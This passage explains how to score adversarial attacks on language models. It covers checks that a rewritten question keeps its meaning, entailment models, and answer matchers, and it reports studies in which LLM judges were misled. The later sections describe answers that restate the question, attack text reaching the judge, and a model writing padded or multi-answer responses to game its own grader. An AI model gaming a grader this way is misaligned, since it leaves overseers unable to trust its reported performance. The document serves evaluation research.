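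Guo and colleagues' own attack had the highest figure on MR, 70.4%, and an ASR of 93.6% in that setting. If the same share of labels survived in all its successes, only about 66% of the reviews the model initially classified correctly would have a valid successful attack against them. This estimate may be too low, because volunteers would also misread some unedited reviews. But 70% agreement is not much above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

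Label consistency is also a weaker condition than preserving a question's meaning. A positive review can lose half its content and remain positive, but the sticker question must keep every number and the direction of the exchange. The equivalent test for question answering would be to check whether a reliable reader still gives the reference answer.

### Weighing damage to the question against damage to the answer

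The criterion from Michel and colleagues, described at the start, sets no fixed minimum for input similarity but weighs the damage to the input against the damage to the output. If x is the original input, x′ is the adversarial text, and b and a are the output's scores against the reference before and after the attack, the criterion is:

similarity(x, x′) + max(0, (b − a) / b) > 1

For example, if an edit leaves the input 0.90 similar to the original and the translation's score falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the sum is 0.90 + 0.15 / 0.60 = 1.15, so the attack succeeds.

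The result is only as reliable as the similarity metric. Suppose an edit to the sticker question changes the 5 stickers to 3, and the model correctly answers 9. A metric that is barely sensitive to numbers gives the two questions a similarity of about 0.99. The output score falls from 1 to 0 because exact match still uses the old reference, 7. Adding the similarity to this drop gives 1.99, almost the highest possible total, even though the model answered correctly.

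Using the same kind of metric for the output causes the opposite error. Suppose an attack faithfully rewords the hotel question with an input similarity of 0.94, and the model changes its answer from "She needs 400 ml in total" to "She needs 270 ml in total". The wrong answer had a BERTScore of 0.971 in the earlier calculation, so the relative fall is 0.029. Adding this to the input similarity gives 0.969, so a real error counts as a failed attack.

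Exact match also removes the trade-off that the criterion is supposed to measure. When a correct answer becomes wrong, the relative fall in score is always 1, so adding any input similarity above zero brings the sum above 1. With raw BERTScore as the input metric, even replacing the question with an unrelated one would give a sum of about 1.83. The criterion therefore suits translations and other outputs with graded scores, but outputs scored only as right or wrong need a separate test of the input.

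### Requiring each question to entail the other

Sharma and colleagues replace closeness with a two-way condition. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. For questions, they ask a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to decide whether each version entails the other. The instructions also require that:

- the new question keeps all key information and adds nothing irrelevant;
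- it assumes no additional knowledge;
- it asks for the same details in consistent terms;
- it has the same correct answer.

The last condition addresses the sticker problem. An answer that is no longer faithful to the supplied passage counts toward the ASR only if the judge accepts the two questions as equivalent.

SECA, an earlier attack that Sharma and colleagues adapt, makes a similar check on every candidate during its search. It uses a language model to test for mutual entailment, added or omitted information, and coherent wording. This takes too much computation for attacks that try thousands of token changes, so Sharma and colleagues use embedding similarity during their search and apply the stricter judge at the end.

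Their test of different similarity cut-offs shows how poor a substitute the cheaper measure is. They used a version of GCG that edits the question one token at a time, on a dataset called FaithEval. For the model Gemma 3 1B, these are some of the success rates before and after the equivalence check:

| Minimum cosine similarity | ASR before the check | ASR after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 6.7% |
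| 0.90 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.99 | 80.0% | 20.0% |

Even at a cut-off of 0.99, the judge rejected three-quarters of the apparent successes, and four-fifths for Llama 3.2 1B. Based on the printed rates, each figure seems to cover only 12 to 15 questions, so 20% is probably three successes out of 15. That is too few to find the best cut-off, but the gap between the two columns is too large to be due to chance.

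The final rates may also understate how often the attack could succeed. A search guided by cosine similarity can choose an invalid edit when a valid one exists, and the check then counts the attempt as a failure.

Some cases remain doubtful even with the judge. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, "What was the total number of shares of common stock" becomes "what was the total number per share of common stock". The model responds that it cannot answer, which is reasonable for a garbled question. In another, "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" becomes a question about which companies compete with it and belong to the same industry. The excerpt they print lists kinds of institution, such as banks and venture funds, but names none, so a refusal could be reasonable if "which companies" is read as a request for names.

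They also treat one attack as equivalent by design because it leaves the question intact and adds at most three tokens at the end. In one case it added the letter "A", and the model invented a list of multiple-choice options. The request for information hadn't changed, but the letter may have suggested a different format. This attack had the highest success rate in most of their tests on open models.

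### What human readers add

Sharma and colleagues had two people apply the same instructions to 150 examples. On whether two questions were equivalent, Cohen's kappa was 0.68 and 0.64 between the judge and each person, and 0.63 between the two people. The judge agreed with them more on whether an answer was faithful to the passage, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.86. Agreeing on whether two questions mean the same thing seems to be harder than agreeing on whether an answer is wrong.

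The judge's precision was 0.82 against one annotator and 0.89 against the other, so the annotators disputed 11% to 19% of the pairs it had accepted. If the same held for successful attacks, a reported ASR of 57% would fall to between 46% and 51%. The correction could be larger, because texts with changed meanings are more likely than valid ones to produce an apparent success.

In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap. They studied models that mark the part of an image described in a query, and manually labeled 310 pairs of original and adversarial queries. Only 48% to 63% of the paraphrases the language models accepted were valid, depending on which of two language models and three sets of instructions they used. One accepted paraphrase replaced "the sauce" with a description of a component that was neither the main ingredient nor the garnish.

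Adding a minimum embedding similarity of 0.825, along with rules against changing capitalization or final punctuation, raised precision to between 60% and 80%. The version with the best balance of precision and recall accepted 85% of the valid paraphrases, but a third of what it accepted was invalid. Zinkovich and colleagues used a strict definition that excluded wordy or riddle-like queries and changes of punctuation, so their results differ from Sharma and colleagues' partly because of what people were asked to judge. Their result also suggests that embedding similarity is useful for removing rewrites that have drifted far from the original, as long as another test detects small changes that reverse the meaning.

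People can also check the attack text without defining equivalence, by answering the adversarial question without seeing the original or the reference answer. If they answer 17 to the edited sticker question, the reference answer of 7 is no longer valid. Readers who compare the two versions side by side might miss the changed verb, especially in a long question.

To correct the numerator of the ASR, a study only needs to check a random sample of the successful attacks. Suppose an attack turns 50 of 100 correct answers into wrong ones, and human checkers review all 50 adversarial texts and find that 10 changed what the correct answer was. If those 10 count as failed attacks, as under Sharma and colleagues' rule, the ASR falls from 50% to 40%. Removing them from the denominator as well gives 40/90, or 44%, but a study that does this should also check the texts of the unsuccessful attacks, because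 a model can repeat its old answer even when a changed verb has made that answer wrong.

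## Entailment models and language-model judges as scorers

Scoring an attack requires deciding whether an answer is correct. Entailment models and language-model judges address this more directly than measures of shared wording or embedding similarity, which cannot establish correctness. An entailment model estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. A language-model judge is given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns a verdict.

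Both have to cope with a wrong number in a fluent paragraph. Suppose the reference answer to the hotel question is "She needs 400 ml in total." and the model under attack replies:

"The hotel has 13 rooms for couples and 14 single rooms, and every room is full. Each bath takes 10 ml of bubble bath, so Isabelle needs 270 ml in total."

Everything in this paragraph is correct except the last number.

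### What an entailment model computes

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis (e), contradicts it (c) or does neither (n). The three probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI).

To use such a model as a scorer, an evaluator has to choose which text is the premise. These invented probabilities show why the choice matters:

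| Answer | Answer implies reference | Answer contradicts reference | Reference implies answer | Average of the two implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She needs 400 ml." | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The paragraph, with 400 ml | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| The paragraph, with 270 ml | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The wrong number gives the last paragraph a very low score, however many correct words surround it, because the model classifies the pair of texts as a whole instead of averaging over tokens. But requiring implication in both directions also penalizes the correct paragraph, since a reference that gives only the total implies nothing about the rooms.

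For question answering, testing only whether the answer implies the reference is therefore better. This test ignores false additions, however, so a paragraph that gives the right total but wrongly says the hotel has 90 rooms still passes. The evaluator also has to turn a bare reference such as "400" into a full statement, because a number alone can't be true or false.

### Entailment metrics against BERTScore

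Chen and Eger (2023), in *MENLI*, built metrics from existing entailment models. They tried five ways of combining the probabilities of entailment, neutrality and contradiction. They tested each with the reference as premise, with the generated text as premise, and with the two directions averaged. For translations, the probability of entailment averaged over both directions worked well. For summaries scored against a reference, the best choice was the probability of entailment minus that of contradiction, with the summary as premise. This is closer to the one-way test above.

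They tested each metric on triplets made up of a reference sentence, a correct paraphrase and a near copy of the reference with an error added. A metric passed if it scored the paraphrase above the near copy. This is much harder than the *DEMETR* test, where the good and bad versions were almost identical. It is also closer to scoring an attack, where a wrong answer may be worded more like the reference than a correct one.

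The table shows the average pass rate for errors of meaning, such as a changed name or number, and the correlation with human ratings of individual translations:

| Metric | Pass rate | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 28.7% | 0.43 |
| BERTScore | 60.9% | 0.62 |
| BLEURT | 79.8% | 0.71 |
| Entailment, RoBERTa model | 92.1% | 0.45 |
| Entailment, DeBERTa model | 92.3% | 0.44 |

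Guessing would pass 50% of the cases, so BERTScore was only slightly better than chance. In one example, the reference sentence was about air pollution killing 1.3 million people each year. BLEURT scored a paraphrase with "one point three million" lower (0.682) than a near copy with 6.9 million (0.767). The RoBERTa entailment metric gave the paraphrase 0.783 and the near copy 0.000.

The RoBERTa model's training included a dataset known to improve numerical reasoning and the handling of negation. The DeBERTa model did equally well without it, so the advantage doesn't depend on that dataset.

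BERTScore's apparent advantage in the last column of the table is on ratings of translations, which reflect more than whether a key fact is correct. On summaries, where people rated several qualities separately, the DeBERTa metric's correlation with ratings of factual consistency was 0.71, compared with 0.22 for BERTScore. For coherence, the DeBERTa metric's correlation was 0.25 and BERTScore's was 0.62. These correlations compare whole summarization systems, not individual summaries, but they suggest that entailment is the better guide to correctness.

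Entailment metrics performed close to chance on fluency errors, such as typos and scrambled word order. That matters less for scoring attacks, because a typo rarely makes an answer wrong. Chen and Eger also found that a metric weighted 20% entailment and 80% BERTScore was about 24% more accurate on the error tests than BERTScore alone, and its correlation with translation ratings was about 4% higher.

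Entailment models tend to handle long answers poorly because most were trained on short sentences. One remedy is to split both texts into sentences and compare them in pairs. Chen and Eger tested an existing method that does this to check summaries directly against their source documents. It passed 53% of their error tests, compared with 72% for the same entailment model applied to the whole texts. Splitting can remove context, since a sentence such as "It fell by half" means little without the one before it.

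### Matching a free-text answer to a reference

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tasks that are both called "LLM-as-a-judge". In the first, the judge has no reference answer and must work out whether the response is correct, which can be as hard as answering the question. In the second, the judge has a reference answer and only has to decide whether the response is equivalent to it in the context of the question. The paper calls this second task answer matching and the model that performs it a matcher.

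In the hotel example, a judge without a reference might also count 27 guests and accept 270 ml. A matcher only has to find 270 ml in the paragraph and compare it with 400 ml. It can also recognize that "0.4 litres" is correct, which a numeric rule would miss unless it converted units.

Chandak and colleagues measured this difference on hard problems from MATH, using a rule-based checker as the ground truth. Scott's π, their measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 as a judge without a reference and 0.98 as a matcher. Since about half the responses were correct, these scores correspond to roughly 86% and 99% agreement. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97.

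MATH answers are mostly numbers and formulas, so the team also hand-graded answers written in words. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Two members of the team compared about 800 responses per dataset with the reference answers, often searching the web or using a calculator. They kept only the questions that both considered specific enough to answer without the multiple-choice options and that had a single correct answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

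On these questions, the larger recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other, and a model with four billion parameters came close. Judges without a reference answer did worse. More than 80% of the errors made by the strongest of these judges were wrong answers marked as right, which lower the reported attack success rate (ASR) of an untargeted attack.

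The matcher's instructions can cause other errors. Under them, it accepts numbers that differ from the reference by less than 1%, so 403 ml would match 400 ml. It also accepts a response that adds other correct answers, as long as the response covers everything in the reference. Selecting questions with one clear answer made matching easier, and the results don't extend to questions with several distinct correct answers. If a question asks for any graph with a certain property, for instance, a program that checks the property is more suitable than a comparison with one example.

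Chandak and colleagues found that evaluating 17 models with free-text answers and a matcher cost no more than giving them multiple-choice questions, because the models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider. Model rankings were also stable across three matchers. However, the researchers tested only ordinary answers, not responses designed to mislead the matcher.

### How an attack can reach the scorer

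The judge's prompt normally includes the question. If the evaluator uses the adversarial version, the wording that misled the model under attack may also mislead the judge. The evaluator can avoid this by giving the judge the original question, provided that the attack has not changed the correct answer.

The attacked model's answer is harder to withhold because the judge has to read it. The answer may repeat part of the adversarial text, including any sentence that looks like an instruction. Extracting the final answer first reduces the judge's exposure to that text but brings back the extraction errors of exact match.

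An attack can also change the style of the model's answers without targeting the judge. The model might write at length, mention several possible answers or restate the question without answering it. If the judge accepts more wrong answers in this style, its error rate on clean answers no longer applies to answers produced under attack.

Most research on how to mislead judges assumes that the manipulator wants a high score, so a manipulation succeeds when it raises the judge's score. In attack scoring, when the answer is wrong, this produces a false right (a wrong answer scored as right).

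### *Gaming the Answer Matcher*

Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested three manipulations that a model could apply to its own answers:

- writing a much longer answer;
- giving several possible answers when unsure;
- placing the correct answer near the start and a conflicting one near the end.

GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B wrote ordinary and manipulated answers to 3,367 questions from MMLU-Pro and all 198 from GPQA-Diamond. Four matchers, the same two models plus Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B, then compared the answers with the references. Each matcher scored the answers once as correct or incorrect and once on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

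According to the paper, every manipulation lowered the average score under binary scoring, except when Gemma graded GPQA-Diamond. Its detailed GPQA results for answers that mention several possibilities are slightly less favorable. Across 16 combinations of matcher, answering model and question type, the manipulated answers had a higher average score in five under binary scoring (two with Qwen3-4B as the matcher) and in seven under graded scoring. Most of these increases were too small to distinguish from chance with about 100 questions per combination.

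Khatore and colleagues also report how often the manipulations succeeded. Under binary scoring, a manipulation succeeded if it turned an "incorrect" into a "correct", which happened for 0% to 9.4% of the questions, averaging 4.3% over the 16 combinations. Under graded scoring, any increase counted as a success, and the rates ranged from 13.0% to 48.9%, averaging 29.4%.

Part of this gap comes from the difference between the two definitions of success. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as a success under graded scoring, even though both scores would fall below any reasonable threshold. Like *ER-MIA*'s "any fall" rule, the graded definition counts random variation in one direction only. To compare the formats fairly, researchers would have to apply a threshold to the graded scores and count how many answers crossed it.

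Binary verdicts probably also have a real advantage. A vague answer that contains part of the truth can earn partial credit on a scale, but it must match the whole reference to pass a binary test. Graded scoring generally gave higher accuracies in this study. Computing an ASR requires a yes-or-no verdict anyway, so asking for one directly avoids choosing a threshold.

The lower average scores are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. The instructions for the several-answers manipulation told the model it did not need to be accurate. Many of its answers were probably worse as a result, and a good matcher should have scored them lower. The results show that these tactics don't raise a model's overall score, but because no human graders labeled the manipulated answers, the results don't show how often a matcher accepted an answer it should have rejected.

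Choosing a matcher only because it is small and inexpensive to run is risky. On some sets of GPQA questions, for example, Gemma marked every answer correct. When a scorer accepts every answer, no attack can count as successful, so the reported ASR is zero.

### Cases in which scorers were misled

Before matchers became common, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) showed in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* how easily judges without a reference could be manipulated. They added a few words to machine-written summaries and dialogue responses. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average overall score given by FlanT5, a small model, rose from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for dialogue. The same words raised scores from Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, though less reliably for summaries.

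When FlanT5 instead had to choose the better of two texts, the manipulation barely worked, raising the altered text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that the second text makes the judge harder to mislead, because the added words have to work against any competing text. A reference answer may give a matcher some of the same protection.

That protection can fail if the instructions are poor. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) gave judges the reference answer and had them score responses that only restated the question. Across 600 questions from six datasets, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 61.8% of these non-answers, GPT-4o 95.8%, GPT-4o mini 98.2% and o1 99.8%. Yet the paper's figures imply that the last three models rejected about 99% of ordinary wrong answers.

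The wording of the prompt probably explains much of this. The prompt's instructions were to accept a response that "aligns with the question" and reject one that states a different answer. A restated question aligns with the question and states no answer, so a judge following these instructions could accept it. The more capable models may have accepted more of these responses because they followed the instructions more literally. Liu and colleagues tested only this standard prompt, so their figures don't show how often a matcher with clearer instructions would make the same mistake.

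The remedy, which is useful regardless of the cause, is to have the judge score each response a second time against a deliberately false reference, such as "Penguin" for the name of a band. A correct answer should pass the first check and fail the second. If a response passes both, the verdict doesn't depend on the reference, and the system flags it. With this second check, overall accuracy was 97.5% for GPT-4o mini, 96.3% for GPT-4o and 99.1% for o1. The check helped GPT-3.5 Turbo much less, and it doubles the number of calls to the judge.

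Non-answers matter in attack scoring because many attacks produce them. Suppose an attack makes 40% of the answers wrong, and a quarter of those only restate the question. A judge that marks all the restatements as correct but makes no other mistakes would give an ASR of 30% instead of 40%.

Judges can also change a verdict after giving it. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that judges gave stable verdicts across repeated evaluations but often reversed them when challenged in a follow-up conversation, especially with a claim of authority. An evaluator should therefore score each answer in a new conversation and keep the first verdict. Agreement between repeated runs also doesn't show that a judge is hard to mislead.

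In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022) took 440 translations that scored in the top third on every metric in their study. They then used three automatic tools to change words until a translation's score on a given metric fell to the bottom third. Two of the tools succeeded often against metrics trained on human ratings, such as BLEURT, less often against BERTScore, and least often against metrics that count shared words.

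These low scores would be errors only if the edits had preserved the meaning. Three members of the team reviewed 240 of the altered translations and judged that, on average, only about 9% were still as adequate as before, so most of the low scores were correct. BLEURT appeared most often among the edits that did preserve meaning, partly because it also appeared most often in the sample. Leiter and colleagues concluded that the tools were unsuitable for finding weaknesses in metrics automatically. Their study shows that BLEURT can wrongly penalize harmless edits, but not how often this happens.

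### Choosing a scorer for each type of answer

No single scorer suits every dataset, and the best choice depends mainly on the form of the correct answer:

| What to score | Suitable scorer | Cost | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | Numeric match, with a matcher for rejected answers | Almost nothing, plus one model call per rejection | Failed extraction; wrong numbers within the tolerance |
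| A short fact | Exact match with aliases, then a matcher | Building the alias list, plus one model call per unlisted answer | Faulty references; responses that name several answers |
| A long answer | A check of each required claim | Human time to list the claims, plus one check per claim | Errors that accumulate over the claims; lost context |
| The amount of change in wording | BERTScore or another similarity metric | A small model run on each pair | Cannot separate harmless rewording from an error |

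Rule-based checks of numerical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, so a language-model matcher only needs to review the rejections. The strict matcher from the earlier example rejected 99% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and reported an ASR of 52% when the true rate was 40%. Suppose a language-model matcher reviews every rejection, wrongly accepting 3% of the wrong answers it sees and wrongly rejecting 3% of the right ones. If its errors are independent of the strict matcher's, the reported ASR becomes 39%. For 400 attacked answers, the review takes about 206 model calls.

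Short facts need the same two steps, with an alias list in place of the numeric rule. The extracted answer should exactly match an alias on the list, to avoid the false matches that containment allows. The matcher needs instructions to fail any response that gives no answer or conflicting answers. A person still has to check some of the questions and their reference answers, since even a perfect matcher will reject a correct answer if the reference is wrong.

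The matcher should also be a fixed version of a model that other researchers can run, because changing the judge can change the result considerably, as in *COPEX*. The hand-labeled sample used to measure the matcher's error rates should include refusals, restated questions and unusually long answers if the attack produces them.

For a long answer, the evaluator can list the claims the reference requires, then use an entailment model or a judge to check whether the answer supports each one. In the bubble-bath paragraph, the essential claim is that Isabelle needs 400 ml, and correct room numbers can't make up for getting that amount wrong. A separate check for contradictions would catch false statements the list doesn't cover.

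The weaknesses of whole-text scores make this approach reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. Sentence splitting performed poorly in *MENLI*, which is a reason for caution, although splitting a text mechanically is different from listing its essential claims in full. Small errors in each check also add up. If an answer must satisfy ten claims and each check wrongly rejects a correct claim 3% of the time, about 26% of fully correct answers will fail at least one check, assuming the errors are independent. Keeping the list short and having a person review answers that fail on only one claim would reduce this problem.

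A similarity score can still be useful alongside the ASR to measure how much the attack changed the model's output. An attack with a low ASR and a large drop in similarity has mostly changed the wording. A high ASR with little change in similarity suggests that the attack replaced a few important words, and those answers are the ones to read first.
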